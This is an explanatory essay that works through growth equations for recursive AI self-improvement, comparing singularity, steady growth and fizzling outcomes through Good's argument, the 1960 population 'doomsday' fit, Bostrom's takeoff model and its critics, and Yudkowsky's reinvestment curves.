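# Growth equations for recursive self-improvement: explosion, steady growth or convergence to a ceiling

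## From Good's argument to a growth equation

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a more capable AI system, which then helps to build its own successor, and so on. Researchers have asked since the middle of the twentieth century where this process would lead. AI systems might quickly become far more capable than people, improve at a steady pace, or improve less and less. One way to make the question precise is to write an equation that relates how fast a system improves to how capable it already is. The equation and a few numbers in it then determine the system's future course.

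The process has begun in a small way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists early cases of AI finding better algorithms for training neural networks, designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helping to write code for new AI systems.

### Good's argument and its gap

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine is good enough to start designing a better one.

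Good writes "clearly" and "unquestionably" where his argument needs another premise. If he is right, each machine can design a better one, but his argument doesn't establish how much better. Suppose that a first machine scores 100 on some measure of skill at designing machines, and that each machine takes a year to design the next. At least four patterns of growth would fit Good's premises. The scores might run 110, 115, 117.5, with each gain half the one before, so that every machine is better than its designer but none ever reaches 120. They might run 110, 120, 130, which has no upper limit, though the yearly gain shrinks from 10 per cent to 9 and then to 8. They might run 110, 121, 133, a gain of 10 per cent every year. Or they might run 110, 132, 172, with the yearly percentage gain rising from 10 to 20 to 30.

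Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same objection in economists' terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input to the feedback loop runs short. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Ord uses the phrase more loosely, for rapidly escalating capability, and Good did not say which he meant.

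### Capability, growth rate and elasticity

Capability, written A, is a number for how good a system is at the relevant work, which here is improving AI. Some authors use A to measure intelligence, while others use it for efficiency, roughly how much useful work the system gets out of a given amount of computing.

A system's growth rate is its speed of improvement divided by its current capability. A system whose capability rises from 50 to 55 in a year has improved at a speed of 5 units a year, which is a growth rate of 10 per cent a year. At a capability of 500, the same speed would be a growth rate of 1 per cent a year.

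Growth rates depend on the scale of measurement, and intelligence has no agreed scale. Ord illustrates the problem with chess, where the usual rating, Elo, is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year gains the same percentage of strength every year, so the same improvement has a falling growth rate in Elo and a constant growth rate in strength.

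A growth equation is a rule that gives the speed of improvement for each level of capability. The symbol for that speed is dA/dt, the number of units A is gaining per year at this moment, much as a speedometer gives kilometres per hour at this moment. The simplest family of rules with room for different outcomes is

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k is the speed of improvement when A equals 1. The feedback exponent p determines how the speed changes as the system gets better. When capability doubles, the speed quadruples if p is 2, doubles if p is 1, rises by about 41 per cent if p is 0.5 and stays the same if p is 0. If p is below 0, the system improves more slowly as it gets better.

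Economists call p an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. With p = 2, a system that is 1 per cent more capable improves about 2 per cent faster. Dividing the speed of improvement by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p-1), which rises with capability if p is above 1, stays constant if p is 1 and falls if p is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the same three cases but let the elasticity change as the system improves, so an elasticity above 1 over one range of capability may not stay above 1 over the next.

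### Solving the equation

The equation looks awkward because A appears on both sides. It becomes easy if one follows the quantity A^(1-p) instead of A. Whenever A obeys the growth equation, A^(1-p) changes at the constant speed (1-p)k. (In calculus, the derivative of A^(1-p) is (1-p)A^(-p) times dA/dt, and the powers of A cancel.) A quantity that changes at constant speed moves along a straight line, here from its starting value A0^(1-p), where A0 is the capability at time zero. Undoing the power gives the solution:

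A(t) = [A0^(1-p) - (p-1)kt]^(-1/(p-1))

This covers every exponent except p = 1, where the solution is the exponential A0·e^(kt), with e about 2.718.

For p above 1, the expression in square brackets starts out positive and falls in a straight line. Capability is 1 divided by a power of that expression, so as the expression nears zero, capability passes every finite level. It reaches zero at the time

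t* = A0^(1-p) / ((p-1)k)

The time to the singularity, t*, also equals 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the present growth rate. A system now growing at 50 per cent a year, with p = 1.2, would reach the singularity in ten years.

Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1-p) times as long as the one before, so when p is greater than 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With p = 2, A0 = 1 and k = 1 per year, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and all of them together take one year. With p = 1 and the same k, every doubling takes about eight months. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last.

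The table gives the capability for six exponents, always with A0 = 1 and k = 1 per year.

| Exponent p | After 6 months | After 5 years | After 10 years | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | – | – | singularity after 1 year |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | – | – | singularity after 2 years |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 1,024 | – | singularity after 10 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 148 | about 22,000 | steady growth |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 12 | 36 | fizzling |
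| 0 | 1.50 | 6 | 11 | fizzling |

After six months, the six systems lie between 1.5 and 2, and p = 1.1 is almost indistinguishable from p = 1. After five years, those two differ by a factor of seven. Estimating the exponent from early data therefore requires very precise measurements of capability, but Ord points out that the available measurements are rough and noisy, while the outcome is extremely sensitive near the borderline.

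In the rows below p = 1, fizzling means that the growth rate falls towards zero, while capability keeps rising without limit. With p = 0.5, the growth rate drops from 100 per cent a year at the start to 17 per cent in year 10. Capability reaches a million after about 2,000 years with p = 0.5 and after about a million years with p = 0, so on a human timescale it may seem to have a ceiling.

The equation dA/dt = kA^p cannot produce a ceiling. The speed kA^p is above zero at every positive level of capability, so improvement never stops, however small p is. A model with a ceiling needs something else that brings the speed down to zero at some level, as overcrowding does in models of animal populations. Ord notes that the standard economic models share this feature of the power law, so diminishing returns alone cannot stop growth in them. A researcher who fits dA/dt = kA^p to data is therefore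 assuming that there is no ceiling.

So there are four outcomes to keep apart. In a singularity, capability in the model passes every finite level before a definite date. In steady growth the growth rate is constant. In fizzling the growth rate sinks towards zero while capability still rises without limit, and in convergence to a ceiling the gains add up to a finite total. (Growth laws that are not powers allow an intermediate case, which outruns every exponential and still has no singularity.)

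### What an infinity in a model means

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. People who work with these equations typically expect them to stop describing the world at some point before t*. He treats the singularity as physicists do, as a sign that the model must fail there and that something it left out must take over. The equation can still be useful if it describes much of the rise in capability better than an exponential would.

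How useful t* is as a forecast depends on the exponent. With p = 2 in the table, capability passes 100 less than four days before the singularity at the end of the year, 1,000 about nine hours before it and a million about half a minute before it. A limit at almost any level, whatever its cause, would therefore stop growth at nearly the same time, so t* is a good estimate of when growth must depart from the equation. With p = 1.1, the singularity comes after ten years, but capability passes 1,000 after five years and a million after seven and a half. A limit at 1,000 would stop growth five years before the singularity, so t* alone would be of little use to a forecaster.

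Some measures can go to infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes at one kind of task, that average becomes infinite, while the share of those tasks it gets right only reaches 100 per cent. The infinity comes from the choice of measure, and the system may still be poor at everything else.

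### The population fit of 1960

An equation of this kind has already met its date. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a growth equation for the human population in *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed the reverse for a species that communicates: people form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

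N = 179 billion / (2026.87 - t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. In the notation used above, the feedback exponent is about 2.01. The growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of people, and the singularity fell on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the fit carried an error of five and a half years either way.

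The equation seemed to describe the past well. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Ord cites later work by the economist Michael Kremer, who also found growth roughly proportional to population over the very long run.

The date has now passed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the world population at about 8.3 billion. The formula was far off well before November. It gives about 54 billion people for mid-2023, when the actual population was 8.06 billion.

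Accounts of when the fit broke down differ by decades. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence from the 1960s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. Both can be right, because the growth rate diverged from the formula long before the population size did. In the early 1970s, the population was about 3.7 billion and growing by 74 million a year, or 2 per cent, according to figures in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018). That was slightly above the formula's rate. But the formula's rate rose to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 3.7 per cent in 2000, while the actual rate declined from the 1970s onwards. The population had been slightly ahead of the curve, and it took about twenty years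 to fall behind.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), makes the break visible by plotting 1/N instead of the population N. If the exponent is 2, 1/N should fall in a straight line. It did so from about 1800 to 2000, on course to reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points bend upwards. Yakovenko also finds that the curve holds only from about 1700. Growth before then followed a slower law, and the speed of growth roughly quadrupled at the changeover, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion around 2030 instead of going to infinity. TechSpot's figure is already higher, although Yakovenko used a World Bank series that runs slightly below the United Nations one.

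Cohen attributes the fit's failure to the fact that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". A shortage of food or room was not the cause. The equation's only variable was the number of people, so it could not represent decisions about family size. An analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) finds that humanity as a whole is likely below replacement fertility as of this year. Von Foerster seems to have expected this kind of failure. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, reports in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he meant it partly to show that extrapolating a fixed model is hopeless when the system can regulate itself.

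An exponent that had fitted about two thousand years of population estimates held for about one more doubling, from 3 billion people to 6 billion. The data gave little warning that the fit would fail, which should concern AI forecasters.

### Who expects which outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue for an explosion, Bostrom because a system that improves itself adds to the effort going into its own improvement, and Yudkowsky because the products of thinking can be used to improve thinking. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had earlier written down equations with a singularity, a finite time at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. Ray Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity unlikely and preferred a law in which growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Defenders of steady growth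 expect research to get harder about as fast as the researchers get better. Those who expect convergence think each round of improvement will add so much less than the last that the total stays bounded.

Ord finds a mixture of these growth patterns plausible. Growth would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research. The growth rate would then climb as AI takes over the work, and settle at a much higher constant value once the rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter. Eventually capability would level off.

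## Bostrom's case for explosion: improving effort divided by difficulty

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom supposes that a machine has reached the general ability of an ordinary adult, and asks how long it would then take to become vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He calls this transition the takeoff, and classes it as fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he doesn't rule out a slow one. Because these definitions depend on duration and not on the shape of the growth curve, he would count exponential growth with a doubling time of a few seconds as explosive, although it has no singularity.

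His equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort spent improving the system, weighted by the quality of the work. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If 100 engineers work on a system and each unit of intelligence takes 20 engineer-years, the system gains 5 units a year. It would gain 10 if the team doubled or if each unit took half as much work. A fast takeoff can therefore happen even as improvement gets harder, if effort grows quickly enough.

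### Why improvement might be easy at human level

People usually make the easiest improvements first, so Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise in many cases. But it can also fall, as it does near the end of a jigsaw puzzle. The corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy because few places remain. He thinks most ways of raising intelligence are now at the slow middle stage. Outside the poorest countries, most of the possible gains from better nutrition have already been made, and all the effort people put into running organizations better adds perhaps a couple of per cent a year to humanity's total capacity.

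Machine intelligence might be different, because a project could be missing only a single insight. When the programmers find it, the system could go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. Recalcitrance could also look high and then suddenly drop. Bostrom imagines an AI with one part that uses specialized techniques and another that can reason about anything. Improving the general part adds nothing to the system's performance as long as its answers are worse than the specialized part's. Once its answers are better, the whole system improves as fast as the general part does, with no increase in effort.

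Bostrom also describes overhangs, which are stocks of resources that already exist when a system becomes able to use them. The internet and the world's libraries could be a content overhang. An AI that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at machine speed, might get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks and then know far more than any person. A hardware overhang exists if human-level software needs only a small part of the computing power its owners can get, so that they could run many copies of it or run it faster. Bostrom estimates that a program that runs on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that already needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

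### The crossover

Bostrom divides optimization power among the system, its project and the rest of the world, and expects the total to rise in two phases. At first most of the effort comes from people. If the system looks promising, its developers work harder, hire more researchers and buy more computers, and the rest of the world takes an interest. Later the system may become so capable that it supplies more effort than its project and the rest of the world combined. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, and allows that it may be a stretch of time.

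Few technologies come close to it. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, gives an example in *Superintelligence 6*. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its own staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours using it. The improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time. They will then work on the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, and it would take very many such rounds for anyone to notice. The feedback would be much stronger if Google's employees depended on its products for nearly everything, because a 10 per cent improvement in the products would then make them almost 10 per cent more productive.

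### The equations in the book

Bostrom puts the mathematics in a box. With I for intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, the equation becomes

dI/dt = O/R

Bostrom works through two cases. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is a constant k, and the system supplies all the effort and puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so O = I. This gives dI/dt = I/k, which has the solution I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, with a doubling time that depends on k. He thinks the doubling time might be a matter of seconds in some scenarios.

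In the other case, people supply a constant effort c before the crossover, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Bostrom considers this roughly in line with the historical record for hardware and software together. If constant effort produces a constant growth rate, each unit of improvement must be getting cheaper as the system gets better. Recalcitrance is then 1/I, and

dI/dt = c/(1/I) = cI

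At the crossover the system's own effort has grown to equal c, so the total has doubled. From then on,

dI/dt = (c + I)/(1/I) = (c + I)I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Bostrom puts a thousandfold gain within 17.9 months of the crossover and the singularity at 18 months. Solving the equation gives 17.97 months for the thousandfold gain, about 19 hours before the singularity. Bostrom adds that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not earlier.

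The figure of 18 months appears twice because, in this model, the time from the crossover to the singularity always equals the doubling time before the crossover. If capacity had been doubling every five years, the singularity would come five years after the crossover. Bostrom's date for the singularity therefore depends entirely on how fast people were improving the system before it could help.

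### Working the cases

The two cases in the box differ both in who supplies the effort and in how recalcitrance behaves. To separate these, let outside effort be c throughout and let the system always add its own effort I. With constant recalcitrance k,

dI/dt = (c + I)/k

and the solution is I = (c + I0)e^(t/k) - c, where I0 is the starting level. Outside help makes the early growth rate high, and the rate then sinks towards 1/k as the system outgrows its helpers. In the long run growth is exponential.

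If recalcitrance falls as k/I, the equation is

dI/dt = (c + I)I/k

It becomes easy to solve if one follows the quantity ln(1 + c/I). This falls at the constant speed c/k and reaches zero when I is infinite. The singularity therefore comes at

t* = (k/c) ln(1 + c/I0)

For a system that starts with a tenth of the outside effort (c = 1 and I0 = 0.1), that is about 2.4k, or 2.4 years if k is one year.

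The table gives the system's intelligence for these values and includes a third case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. All three rows have the same recalcitrance at the crossover, I = 1.

| Recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | 0.33 | 2.0 | – | – | singularity after 2.4 years |
| constant | 2.0 | 7.1 | 21 | 162 | steady growth in the long run |
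| rises as I | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 7.1 | fizzling |

The system that ends in a singularity trails the others for two years. Its recalcitrance starts at ten times that of the constant case because it is much less intelligent then. It catches up with the constant case only at I = 10, five weeks before the singularity. Slow progress before the crossover is therefore poor evidence against an explosion. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

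Two systems that start out growing at the same rate can reach a singularity at different times, depending on who supplies the effort. The system in the top row initially grows at 110 per cent a year, mostly because of outside help. A system with the same initial growth rate and the same falling recalcitrance, but no outside help, would reach its singularity after 11 months instead of 2.4 years, because every gain would feed fully into the next.

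If recalcitrance varies as I^q, the crossover adds 1 to the feedback exponent p. Here q is positive if improvement gets harder and negative if it gets easier. Well before the crossover, effort is nearly constant, so p is about -q. Well after it, effort is nearly proportional to I, so p is about 1 - q. Bostrom is therefore right that the crossover speeds up a takeoff for any q, but a singularity requires p above 1, which means recalcitrance must keep falling.

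Any sustained power-law rise in recalcitrance means fizzling, but the fizzling can be very mild. With q = 0.1, a system that starts out growing at 100 per cent a year becomes a thousand times as capable in ten years, by which time its growth rate has only halved. That would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense. As long as the initial growth is fast, the arithmetic supports his claim that a fast or moderate takeoff is possible with slightly rising recalcitrance.

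As long as effort continues, intelligence reaches a ceiling only if recalcitrance becomes infinite at some finite level of intelligence. For example, recalcitrance might equal k/(1 - I/1,000), which is about 11 per cent above k at I = 100, twice k at 500 and infinite at 1,000. The system's intelligence would grow almost exponentially at first, then level off as it approached 1,000. The physical limits that Bostrom mentions would have this effect.

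### Are the overhangs still there?

Grace thinks the chapter's case for low recalcitrance is weak. She asks why an AI that can read at great speed wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The same objection applies to hardware, since a project that could get better results by buying more computers would probably have bought them already. The overhangs are also one-off events, since a library is new to a system only once.

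James Fodor makes similar points in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018). He argues that researchers with a promising system would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get, and that a single missing insight is implausible for something as complex as human intelligence. He considers Bostrom's arguments circular because each assumes rapid progress in some part of the system to show that the whole could progress rapidly. The two-part AI, for example, explains how steady progress in one part could stay hidden for a while, but a fast takeoff would still require that part to be improving fast. However, Fodor is arguing against a takeoff of days or hours, and most of his objections are weaker against the moderate takeoff that Bostrom also considers likely.

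By 2026 the objection has turned out right about content. Developers trained their models on internet text long before the models could do research, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace of progress. The objection is weaker on hardware. Grace and Fodor were right that developers would use all the hardware they could get, but training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that already uses all its hardware can still run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands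 of researchers these companies now employ.

In Bostrom's equation, an overhang multiplies I once but doesn't change the exponent, so it cannot turn fizzling into an explosion. It can, however, move a system past the crossover. The system in the top row of the table starts 2.4 years from its singularity. A tenfold jump in I at the start would put it at the crossover, about eight months from the singularity.

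### Will the system's own effort grow large enough?

Grace concludes that if the overhangs are one-off, the argument must rest on an enormous rise in optimization power. She accepts that effort will increase if people become excited about a project. But projects attract more effort all the time without coming to contribute as much to their own improvement as the rest of the world does. Bostrom also gives no figures for how far effort will rise or where the crossover lies.

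She also looked for evidence that more effort brings faster progress in renewable energy, where public funding in rich countries jumped in the early 1980s after the oil crisis. The measures of progress she found responded surprisingly little, and some were almost straight lines. This is only one example, and she chose it partly because she expected its funding to be unstable. Money may also take years to turn into better technology. Still, the example suggests that a rise in spending may not mean an equal rise in optimization power.

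*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supplies some of the missing figures. It estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while the effective number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent. The 25-fold figure is the product of tenfold yearly growth in effective training computation, which makes each system better, and 2.5-fold growth in the computing available to run the systems. This assumes that research ability grows in proportion to both. If AI effort kept growing at close to that rate, it would overtake human effort in about three years, even if it began at one ten-thousandth of the human level.

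Chan and colleagues cite a more direct measure from the AI company Anthropic. The share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Taken at face value, this put the company about halfway to the crossover, which is at 50 per cent. However, the crossover depends on how much of the improvement AI systems cause, and their share of tasks is only a rough guide to that. If people still do the work that determines how fast the systems improve, the crossover is further away than the percentage implies. Even so, Grace's doubt that any project would supply much of its own input looks weaker than it did when she wrote.

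### Benthall's argument from prediction

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, challenges Bostrom's treatment of the denominator, recalcitrance. He writes optimization power as αI + β, where β is the outside effort, and assumes that recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence. The speed of improvement then approaches a constant as intelligence increases, so growth becomes approximately linear and there is no explosion. This is essentially the case in the bottom row of the table. Benthall wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, but he is right that the box has no worked example of it.

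To find out how recalcitrance behaves, Benthall proposes looking at particular tasks. He chooses prediction, since an agent that cannot predict the results of its changes can hardly improve itself. His model agent follows Bayes' rule, which combines a prior, the probabilities it gave to various hypotheses beforehand, with new data. Such an agent could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be more than perfectly accurate.
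- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but by definition the prior contains whatever the agent has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- It could collect better data, but for this it must deal with the outside world, and how hard that is depends on the world.

Recalcitrance becomes infinite as accuracy and speed reach their limits. Benthall concludes that an AI's intelligence could not explode through rewriting its own algorithms, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

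Benthall also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, as *Don't Fear the Reaper*. Readers there pointed out that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which hardly anyone disputes. If the limit lies far above human intelligence, an explosion could still happen before a system reaches it. Another reader objected that good reasoning consists largely of finding workable approximations when data and memory are scarce. A system can get much better at that without new hardware, and it can also learn better priors from experience.

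The same reader argued that Benthall's conclusion holds only if recalcitrance rises at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters. Recalcitrance would have to rise that fast to keep the speed of improvement from increasing, but any rise lowers the percentage growth rate. The reader's condition is therefore stricter than necessary if the question is whether growth fizzles out. The reader is right, though, that Benthall doesn't estimate how steeply recalcitrance rises. His limits show that there is a ceiling but not how high it is, so intelligence could still go from human level to far beyond it. His point about data is stronger now that developers are running short of internet text.

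### An equation that fits any history

Grace sets out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and marks the equation "true by definition". *What is optimization power, formally?*, a LessWrong post, makes the same complaint more sharply, objecting that the book explains optimization power only through recalcitrance and the rate of change, which leaves all of these terms undefined. Bostrom himself calls the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its parts.

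No result could contradict the equation if recalcitrance is simply whatever number makes it balance. Suppose 100 engineers raise a system's intelligence by 5 units in one year, and 200 engineers raise it by 5 units in the next. The equation then implies that recalcitrance has doubled, from 20 to 40 engineer-years per unit. If the 200 engineers had raised it by 20 units instead, the equation would imply that recalcitrance had halved. The equation becomes testable only when someone measures effort and intelligence separately and commits to a curve for recalcitrance.

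Intelligence may not be a single number. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), Fodor accuses Bostrom of switching between different meanings of the word. When Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI, intelligence means the ability to do everything people can do. When Bostrom writes dI/dt, it means one quantity on one scale. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. This is mathematically possible. If two abilities x and y each speed up the other, so that dx/dt = y and dy/dt = x, both end up growing exponentially. But the reply depends on the abilities helping one another in this way, and Fodor argues that some may not.

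Bostrom's assumption that O = I partly solves this problem. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes the assumption explicit by treating intelligence as a kind of optimization power and measuring both in the same units. If a system is worth 50 engineers, its intelligence is 50. Recalcitrance is then the number of engineer-years it takes to add one more engineer's worth of ability, which a researcher could in principle estimate.

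The estimate of recalcitrance depends heavily on counting effort correctly. Bostrom's example assumes constant effort while capacity doubles every 18 months, so recalcitrance falls as 1/I and growth leads to a singularity. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same growth in capacity would imply constant recalcitrance, and steady growth after the crossover. If effort had grown faster than capacity, recalcitrance would have been rising, and the growth rate would fall after the crossover.

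Bostrom concedes in a note that the chip industry's investment and workforce grew, but suggests that hardware and software together might still have doubled every 18 months per unit of input. Hoffman is less sure, citing a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries with exponentially falling costs, where production doubled faster than costs halved. If production is a fair stand-in for effort, then effort grew faster than performance per dollar, and recalcitrance was rising. Hoffman considers the evidence ambiguous, because some of the fall in costs came from technical progress outside the industry. But the evidence gives little support to the falling recalcitrance that Bostrom's singularity depends on.

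## Yudkowsky's case for explosion: returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published a year before *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for the kind of evidence that Bostrom's equation requires. He studies cognitive reinvestment, in which a system uses the output of its thinking to become better at thinking. For example, it might write itself better algorithms or earn the money to rent more computers. The key unknown is how much extra thinking power a unit of invested thinking produces.

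### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. With k = 0.5, a burst of 1,000 neutrons leads to 500 more, then 250, and the total never reaches 2,000. With k above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when he shut it down after 28 minutes.

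The delay between generations mattered as much as k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late because they were released by the breakdown of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

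Yudkowsky describes three futures for AI in these terms. If k is below 1, millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician achieve little more than one copy does, and nobody finds it worthwhile to build them. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. An explosion needs a k well above 1 and prompt reinvestment, which a system could achieve by rewriting its software or moving onto more of the world's existing computers. Waiting for a new chip factory would be too slow. Speed matters because an investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour, compounded, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that grows a hundredfold but takes a year to pay out.

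The ratio of each round's gain to the one before, k, is a good test of whether gains die out. In the series of machine scores that fit Good's premises, k is 0.5 where every gain is half the last, 1 where the gains are equal and 1.1 where the scores grow by 10 per cent a round. A constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, however large k is, and leads to a singularity only if the rounds also get shorter. Yudkowsky's explosion, like Bostrom's, can be a very steep exponential.

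The comparison with a nuclear pile is misleading because it treats k as fixed. Neutrons don't get better at splitting atoms, so a pile's k stays the same until somebody moves a control rod or adds bricks. An AI's k could rise or fall with each round of self-improvement. The comparison also makes diminishing returns look more limiting than they are, because a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, while a system with diminishing returns may keep improving forever.

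Yudkowsky mentions other differences. A rational system would look for ways round an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out. Fermi also understood his pile well enough to calculate that it would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understands the range of possible AI designs well enough to make a similar calculation.

### Solving the reinvestment curves

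To make the debate more exact, Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down a curve relating cumulative investment to output. He solves only one such curve himself, but the others are not hard. Let P be the system's capability (A in the earlier equations) and w the cumulative work, meaning all the thinking that has gone into improving it so far. If the system puts all its capability into improving itself, then

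dw/dt = P

and the future depends only on how P varies with w. Suppose first that P = w^a, where a is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative work doubles. Each unit of work then adds aw^(a-1) to capability, and the system does P units of work a year, so dP/dt = aw^(a-1)P. Writing w as P^(1/a) gives

dP/dt = aP^(2 - 1/a)

This is the growth equation again, with a feedback exponent p = 2 - 1/a. If a = 2, p is 1.5 and there is a singularity. If a = 1, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If a = 1/2, p is 0 and capability grows linearly. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls as capability rises when a = 2, stays constant when a = 1, and rises in proportion to capability when a = 1/2.

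With a logarithmic curve, P = ln w, the equation becomes dP/dt = Pe^(-P). Capability grows for ever, but its growth rate, e^(-P), shrinks very quickly. With P = 1 - e^(-w), each unit of work adds e^(-w), which is the same as 1 - P, so

dP/dt = P(1 - P)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that fills its habitat. Capability levels off at 1.

The table compares each curve under constant outside effort with the same curve when the system supplies the effort. Capability starts at 1, except in the last row, where it starts at 0.01. The constant effort equals the starting capability.

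| Curve | Constant effort, after 10 years | Reinvested, after 10 years | Course when reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = e^w | about 22,000 | – | singularity after 1 year |
| P = w^2 | 121 | – | singularity after 1 year |
| P = w | 11 | about 22,000 | steady growth |
| P = w^(1/2) | 3.3 | 6 | fizzling (a straight line) |
| P = ln w | 2.5 | 3.3 | fizzling |
| P = 1 - e^(-w) | 0.10 | 0.996 | ceiling at 1 |

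Feedback changes a curve's shape as well as its speed. It turns an exponential into a singularity, a straight line into an exponential, and a square root into a straight line. The last curve has diminishing returns from the start, yet with feedback it looks almost exponential for a while. As capability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the growth rate falls only from 99 to 90 per cent a year.

Yudkowsky's own sketch of the fizzle uses a logarithm, but his version converges to a ceiling. He starts with an amount of work w and in each round adds only the latest output to the original w, giving log(w), then log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 100, capability goes from 4.61 to 4.65 and stays there. If every round's output accumulated, capability would reach about 6.5 after a hundred rounds and keep rising without limit.

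### Moore's law folded back on itself

The curve Yudkowsky does solve comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. In 2001 he asked Ray Kurzweil why the trend on Kurzweil's chart kept to the same schedule even after computers had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. But the schedule would hold only if chips got harder to design exactly as fast as the designers got better, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this.

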